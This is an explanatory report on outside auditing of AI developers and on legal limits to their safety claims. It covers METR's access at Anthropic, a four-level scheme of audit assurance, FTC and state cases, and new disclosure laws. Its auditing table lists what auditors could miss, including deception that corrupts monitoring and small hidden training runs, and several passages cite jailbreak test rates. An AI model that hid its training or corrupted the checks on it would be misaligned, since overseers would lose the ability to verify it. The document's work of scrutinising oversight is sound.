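Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and desks. According to the Japanese editor Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain kinds of sensitive information.

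Anthropic said it wants to be accountable but cannot publish everything, because some details would help malicious actors and others are commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can see those details and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

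Three weeks later, METR published the first large product of its deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. Anthropic announced the new access about nine weeks into the work.

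METR's main estimate is that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also reported how the answer depended on its choices:

| Analysis | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of test results | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
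| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR published the whole range, from 1.1 to 2.9, which developers rarely do for their own safety figures. An evaluator could have reported only 2.9 to get an alarming headline, or a developer only 1.1 to get a reassuring one.

Readers have to take much of the rest on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

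Even METR's team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. An assessment based on confidential interviews is hard for anyone else to repeat.

### Four levels of assurance

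The authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* want every outside check to state how much confidence it deserves. They propose four levels:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
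| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, logs and staff in several departments | Sloppy work; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to all models and the power to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
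| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The most important step for best-case figures is from level 1 to level 2. A level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, and might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a danger. A reader would have to treat that like any other claim that testers found nothing. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and can see which results the company left out of its announcement.

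The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It counts METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. METR's work inside Anthropic looks more like level 2, judging by its length and the staff interviews, but it covered one question rather than the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

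The proposal also warns that an accurate audit of one system can be misleading about the company as a whole. Auditors may examine the flagship product while a riskier version runs internally or at a customer's site. A small change to a filter or tool can also make a system behave differently from the one they tested.

Several of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and so stand to benefit from more auditing. The cost figures are guesses, which the authors say have "very high uncertainty".

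### Who pays, who chooses the question and who may publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the October assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need developers' fees.

In its report on the four-company pilot, METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected its judgement calls. It contested relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

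SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

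The criticism that METR lacks authority is hard to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. The criticism that METR lacks independence is less conclusive. It has twice published findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, in May on the inadequate evidence in the February risk report and in November on the early-warning threshold. These findings show that METR is willing to criticise the company, but readers can't tell from them what it chose to leave out.

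A paid auditor would have a different problem, because its income would depend on the companies it audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapse of Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can raise doubts about the auditor's independence. An AI auditor might struggle to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers. The paper therefore calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies they audit.

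Who chooses the question can matter as much as the funding. GAO chose its own scenarios, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports start from the arguments Anthropic chose to make. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own measures and widen the investigation if they find something unexpected.

The terms of publication changed considerably during 2026:

| METR's work | Material | The company's rights |
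|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Internal models and answers to questions | No veto over the public report, but it could redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace of improvement, August to October | Internal data and interviews | Redaction, which METR could disclose |

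A company that expected a bad result could have left the pilot without anyone outside knowing. Security vendors can similarly skip a MITRE evaluation, but their absence is visible. METR described the pilot as an improvement on earlier arrangements but said it was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

The right to veto did not lead to more redaction. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments did not lead them to change any conclusions. That review was fairly light and used only the risk report. The later assessment had better terms but much more redaction, probably because METR had seen much more confidential information.

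Companies have good reason to be careful about which outsiders they give access to, because an evaluator that knows several developers' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR, one such evaluator, said that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Limited time also restricts what evaluators can find. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks, while UK AISI had only a few days for its early tests of Fable 5. A developer can truthfully call its model independently tested even if testers had only a few days before launch, so readers need to know how long the testers had and whether the developer could still act on what they found.

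### The White House accord and common standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

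In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

A promise to use outside auditors is a start, but its value depends on the terms of the audit. One company could keep the promise by giving a team months of access and the right to publish, and another by commissioning a three-week review. Both could then advertise that independent auditors had examined their models.

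Common standards would make such claims easier to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Under AEF-1, evaluators choose their own methods, disclose conflicts of interest, and cannot be paid based on the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has also issued initial best practices.

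*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a non-profit body to supervise the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The dispute over AMTSO, where security vendors outnumbered testers, is a reason to keep AI developers from dominating such a body.

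### Repeating a test after the model has changed

In the invented example of Acme's email agent, 48 of 600 attacks succeeded. If a second firm ran 600 comparable attacks on the same version, chance alone could produce about 18 more or fewer successes (1.96 × √(2 × 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 600), or about 3.1 percentage points). A repeat with between 30 and 66 successes would therefore be consistent with the original. If 90 attacks succeeded, the second firm would have good evidence that the attacks, the grading or the system had changed.

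AI systems change so often that the version tested may no longer exist when outsiders try to repeat the test. GAO tested the chatbots in spring and released its report in November. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and two successors. If outsiders failed to reproduce GAO's results today, that would not show that GAO was wrong, because the safeguards could have improved since.

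To check the original figure, an outsider needs the old model with its old safeguards and settings. The outsider should also run the same test on the current version to find out whether the figure still holds. Testing both versions at the same time is best, because any difference then comes from the system rather than from the testers' skill or newer attack methods. Developers could make this possible by keeping each tested version available to evaluators, even after withdrawing it from sale.

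Fable 5 shows why developers need to preserve a model's safeguards along with the model. The July version has the same name as the launch version but an extra classifier, so testing it can't confirm or refute the claims made at launch. CAISI tried both sets of safeguards, so Anthropic was evidently able to give testers the original ones.

An evaluator can also limit how long its findings apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each audit list the model version, safeguards and uses it covers, and that its certification lapse or drop to a lower level when one of these changes materially. At level 2, auditors would also compare statistical patterns in the model's outputs to confirm that customers are getting the audited version. But auditors and developers have not agreed on how large a change should require a new audit. A developer that changes its filters weekly would never have a valid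 certificate if every update counted. If only new models counted, a June certificate for Fable 5 would still have been valid when the model returned in July.

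## What the law requires of published safety claims

The White House accord and METR's access to Anthropic both rest on voluntary promises. US advertising law is binding and already covers much of what AI developers tell customers. California, New York and the European Union have added disclosure requirements specific to AI.

### Factual claims and boasts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under that ban, its substantiation policy requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before advertising it. The amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the evidence those words imply. Evidence gathered after publication does not excuse a company that lacked a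 reasonable basis, although the FTC may decide not to sue over a claim that turns out to be true.

Vague boasting, which lawyers call puffery, is exempt from this requirement. In its policy on deception, the FTC (1983) says it generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. When companies sue each other over false advertising, courts ask whether a claim is specific and measurable to decide whether it is puffery.

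In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc* (Jolly, 2000), a jury found Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." misleading, but an appeals court reversed the result. The court held that the slogan alone was only an opinion. The slogan did convey misleading facts when it appeared beside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut had not shown that those facts influenced anyone's choice of pizza.

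In *Castrol Inc. v. Pennzoil Company* (Rosenn, 1993), the court found a Pennzoil advertising claim literally false. Pennzoil had claimed that its motor oil "outperforms any leading motor oil against viscosity breakdown", meaning the loss of the oil's resistance to flow. It relied on a test of the percentage of viscosity an oil lost, which engineers had designed to compare batches of the same oil, not different types. Pennzoil's oil tied with Castrol's on one of the two tests the industry accepted and did worse on the other. The court also refused to treat Pennzoil's promise of better engine protection as a boast, because comparative research could measure it and Pennzoil itself cited tests.

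Pennzoil's percentage has the same weakness as a relative reduction. An oil that thins from 12 units to 10 loses 17% of its viscosity, while one that thins from 10 to 9 loses 10% but ends up thinner.

"Blocks 95% of attacks" is a factual claim, so a developer needs evidence before publishing it. Anthropic could probably substantiate a claim limited to its test of 10,000 synthetic prompts. Without that limit, the claim is riskier, because customers might reasonably take it to cover real attackers. When a claim has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one.

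"Most robust" could be either puffery or a factual claim. On its own, "our most robust safeguards yet" resembles the pizza slogan. Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 is closer to the motor oil claim because it reported an outside partner's ranking and a 0% compliance rate. Tushnet (2018) describes a similar case about electrical equipment, *Universal Electric Corp. v. Baldwin*, in which a federal court refused to dismiss the words "more robust, safe and secure" as puffery because the seller had tied them to specific design features.

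OpenAI's description of Astra as the most aligned model in the world would probably count as a boast, or puffery, because there is no agreed way to measure alignment. If so, the claim that is hardest to check also carries the least legal risk. These predictions are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *A Circuit-by-Circuit Review of the False Ad Puffery Defense* (2022) found that the same words can be puffery in one federal circuit and grounds for a lawsuit in another.

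### When a true figure is still deceptive

A developer can break the FTC's rules with a figure that is literally true, because the agency looks at the overall impression an advertisement makes on a reasonable member of its audience. Accurate text further down may not correct a misleading headline, and a true statement can deceive by leaving out something the reader needs. The FTC also presumes that claims about safety matter to buyers.

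These principles could apply to OpenAI's "up to 80%" claim, because its post gave 65% for two of the three topics. The FTC might need evidence of how readers understood the phrase, such as a survey like its window study. OpenAI could reply that the full range was one click away. The FTC judges a claim aimed at specialists by what specialists know, so a selective figure in a launch post is easier to challenge than the same figure in a system card.

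The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's self-regulator, told BP America to stop saying that its oil was "57% better" or to add the conditions under which that was true, according to BBB National Programs' *NAD Examines Advertising for Castrol GTX*. The figure applied only to certain European Mercedes-Benz vehicles, under a European carmaker's own test. The regulator wanted those limits in the claim itself rather than in a disclaimer. BP objected that consumers had a right to know about oils that exceed minimum standards.

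By that standard, when Anthropic reported 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, it should have stated in the same sentence that testers were attacking Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Two government cases have centered on a performance figure for an AI product. Both ended in settlements, so no court ruled on either figure.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an AI system presents as fact. Texas investigated the company under the state's consumer protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) calls it the first settlement of its kind over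 generative AI by a state attorney general.

The Texas Attorney General called the figures "likely inaccurate" but published no error rate of his own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that its error rate was accurate and that no industry-wide system existed for classifying such errors by risk (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*).

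The company can fairly cite the lack of a common scale in its defence, but without one, the rate depended heavily on the definition of "severe". A summary with a wrong date might not count, and a stricter definition would lower the rate without improving the software.

Verifying the figure would also have taken a lot of work. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to support the claim with 95% confidence. If each check took a clinician five minutes, the checks would have taken 25,000 hours. The company did have enough summaries to check. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million. If the advertised rate is per summary, fewer than 54 in 5.4 million would contain a severe error.

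Texas's settlement with Pieces imposed no fine, though the law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims*, 2024). Pieces agreed that if it advertises a metric, it will explain what the metric means and how it calculated the result. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that an outside auditor's confirmation can replace that explanation. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and likely misuses. The terms last five years, and *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) reports that the state will check compliance periodically.

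These terms would have required Pieces to define "severe" and state the denominator, but not to publish the rate of less severe errors. Pieces could therefore have kept "less than one in 100,000" in the headline.

### Workado and the 98% accurate detector

The FTC's case against Workado involved a number closer to a best-case figure, because it came from a real test. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate, mainly to marketers and other writers.

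According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built Workado's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The students tested it on several kinds of text and put the results online. Workado used the academic-writing result and ran no tests of its own.

| Text in the students' tests | Measure | Result |
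|---|---|---|
| Academic | Share of all texts classified correctly | 98.3%, the advertised figure |
| Non-academic, by people and AI | Share of all texts classified correctly | 74.5% at best |
| Non-academic, by AI only | Share recognised as AI-written | 53.2% |

The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, because customers were checking marketing copy rather than research abstracts. A developer would risk a similar allegation if it tested a safeguard on one kind of attack and advertised the result as if it applied to attacks in general.

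The FTC chose an unfavourable number for its announcement. Its April 2025 press release gives 53% as the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but in the complaint that figure is the detection rate for AI-written text alone. The best overall accuracy was 74.5%. If half the texts in that test were AI-written and both results come from it, the detector was right about 96% of the human-written ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2). The complaint describes the tool as "barely better than a coin toss" for AI-written marketing text. That is fair for AI-written texts, but a coin toss would also mislabel half the human-written texts, while the detector would mislabel about 4% of them under the same assumptions.

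The FTC reports that its commissioners approved the final Workado order 3–0 in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The proposed order, described in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), set a 20-year term and also required the company to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim.

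That posting rule would be useful for safety figures generally, because readers could see at once which test a number came from, but it binds only Workado. For other AI products, Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) concluded that the standards for adequate evidence were still developing and would probably involve information about a model's training and testing.

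### The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing one unnamed source, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. The same source said the FTC planned to make top executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but the agency declined to comment further. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators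 may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The FTC has not accused either company of deception.

Also on 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They also say OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT.

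OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The company also described its version for teenagers, which limits exposure to content about self-harm and violence. No court has tested the states' allegations, and according to Fortune's article, all of them may predate the teenage version, which OpenAI introduced in August.

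Texas has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. By 17 November, California's attorney general had also sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

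The eight states' complaint about testing, as Fortune describes it, concerns a general assurance rather than a percentage, so it may be harder to prove than the case against Workado. OpenAI could argue that "adequate" testing is a matter of opinion, and the states could answer that parents take a safety promise more seriously than a pizza slogan.

### Disclosure laws for AI developers

Advertising law applies to the claims a company chooses to make, while the newer AI laws also require developers to disclose certain information whether or not they advertise it.

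| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main disclosure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, and a public summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar documents, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
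| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | A detailed report to the EU's AI Office | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Three proposals in Congress | None is law | Depends on the proposal | – |

SB 53 has the most direct rule on safety claims. It bars developers of frontier models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties.

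SB 53 defines both catastrophic risk and frontier models narrowly. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, weapons or a cyberattack. OpenAI's 65–80% reduction concerns conversations with individual users in distress, so the law would not apply to it even if it were misleading. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally dangerous model that stays below the threshold.

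Anthropic's claims about jailbreaks of Fable 5 are a better test of SB 53, because they concern help with cyberattacks. If the model is above the computing threshold, the attorney general could argue that "over 1,000 hours of testing" was misleading because it omitted that the testers had attacked another model. Anthropic could answer that it had explained this in the system card and that Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards was a reasonable stand-in. That would be a strong defence under the good-faith exception, so SB 53 probably would not have made Anthropic change the sentence.

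The law's reporting duties would not have changed the sentence either. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to give trial counts, baselines or intervals. The law is more useful against missing information. A developer that redacts a document has to describe and justify the redaction as far as its security concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It also has to explain material changes to its framework within 30 days, which makes it harder to move a danger threshold quietly.

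California's lawsuit against OpenAI may not test SB 53. Public nuisance claims long predate that law, and the state can challenge deceptive statements under ordinary consumer law.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's SB 53, so it would probably also allow a true but selective figure. It gives developers much less time to report serious incidents than California's usual 15 days, and it sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Faster reports could give outsiders facts to challenge a claim, but they would not make the developer publish a baseline with its percentage.

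The EU code would help the regulator more than the public. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but is still subject to the Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The report includes test results and random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from those tests. Because the samples are random, the developer can't send only its best examples.

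The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing it would help assess or reduce the risks. A launch post could therefore claim "6x fewer failures" without giving the two underlying rates, even if the AI Office had them. The Commission can fine a company that answers its formal requests with incomplete or misleading information, so selective reporting is riskier with the regulator than with customers.

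Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, which are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

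Government evaluators inside OpenAI could have checked the starting rates behind its 65–80% figure. This would resemble METR's arrangement with Anthropic, but with legal force. Requiring approval before release would let a regulator reject weak evidence, but a developer could still advertise the best result from an approved test unless the regulator also set rules for announcements.

### Whether liability makes developers publish less

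A developer can be sued over a number it publishes but may be safe if it publishes only praise. For example, the Pieces settlement requires the company to define its metrics only if it advertises them, so the company could comply most easily by removing every number from its marketing.

Explaining a number can add to the legal risk. National Law Review's *Third Circuit Irons Out "Powerful" Performance False Advertising Dispute* describes a case in which a company defined in small print what it meant by superior performance. The court held that such a definition can make a claim precise enough to prove false, even if few customers read the definition. A cautious lawyer might conclude that leaving the measure undefined is better.

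Unflattering figures carry a different risk. The eight states say the harms from ChatGPT were foreseeable, and OpenAI's published estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent could help them argue that the company knew of the danger. That risk might lead another developer not to measure the problem, or at least not to publish the results.

Withholding results protects a company less than it seems to, however. The FTC has demanded internal documents, and an unfavourable result hidden from customers would look worse in court than a published one. A detailed claim is also harder to attack as misleading. If OpenAI had published the August and October failure rates for each topic, a regulator could hardly have accused it of hiding the starting point. The small-print ruling is a danger mainly to companies whose definition doesn't match their results.

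Lawmakers can reduce the remaining incentive to stay silent by making some figures compulsory, as the FTC did for home insulation. Sellers had no standard way to measure how well insulation kept heat in, so buyers could not compare products. The FTC's rule set a test method and required sellers to disclose the result in their advertising. The agency justified this general duty to disclose by arguing that buyers could not reasonably protect themselves without a common measure, so it did not need to show that each seller had deceived anyone.

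A rule like that would change how developers report literally true best-case figures, because they could no longer choose the measure or leave it out. It would be harder to write for AI than for insulation, since attackers adapt and developers could train their models on a fixed set of attacks. Regulators could instead standardize how the figure is presented, for example by requiring any company that advertises a reduction to print beside it the two rates being compared, the number of trials and the result for the worst category.
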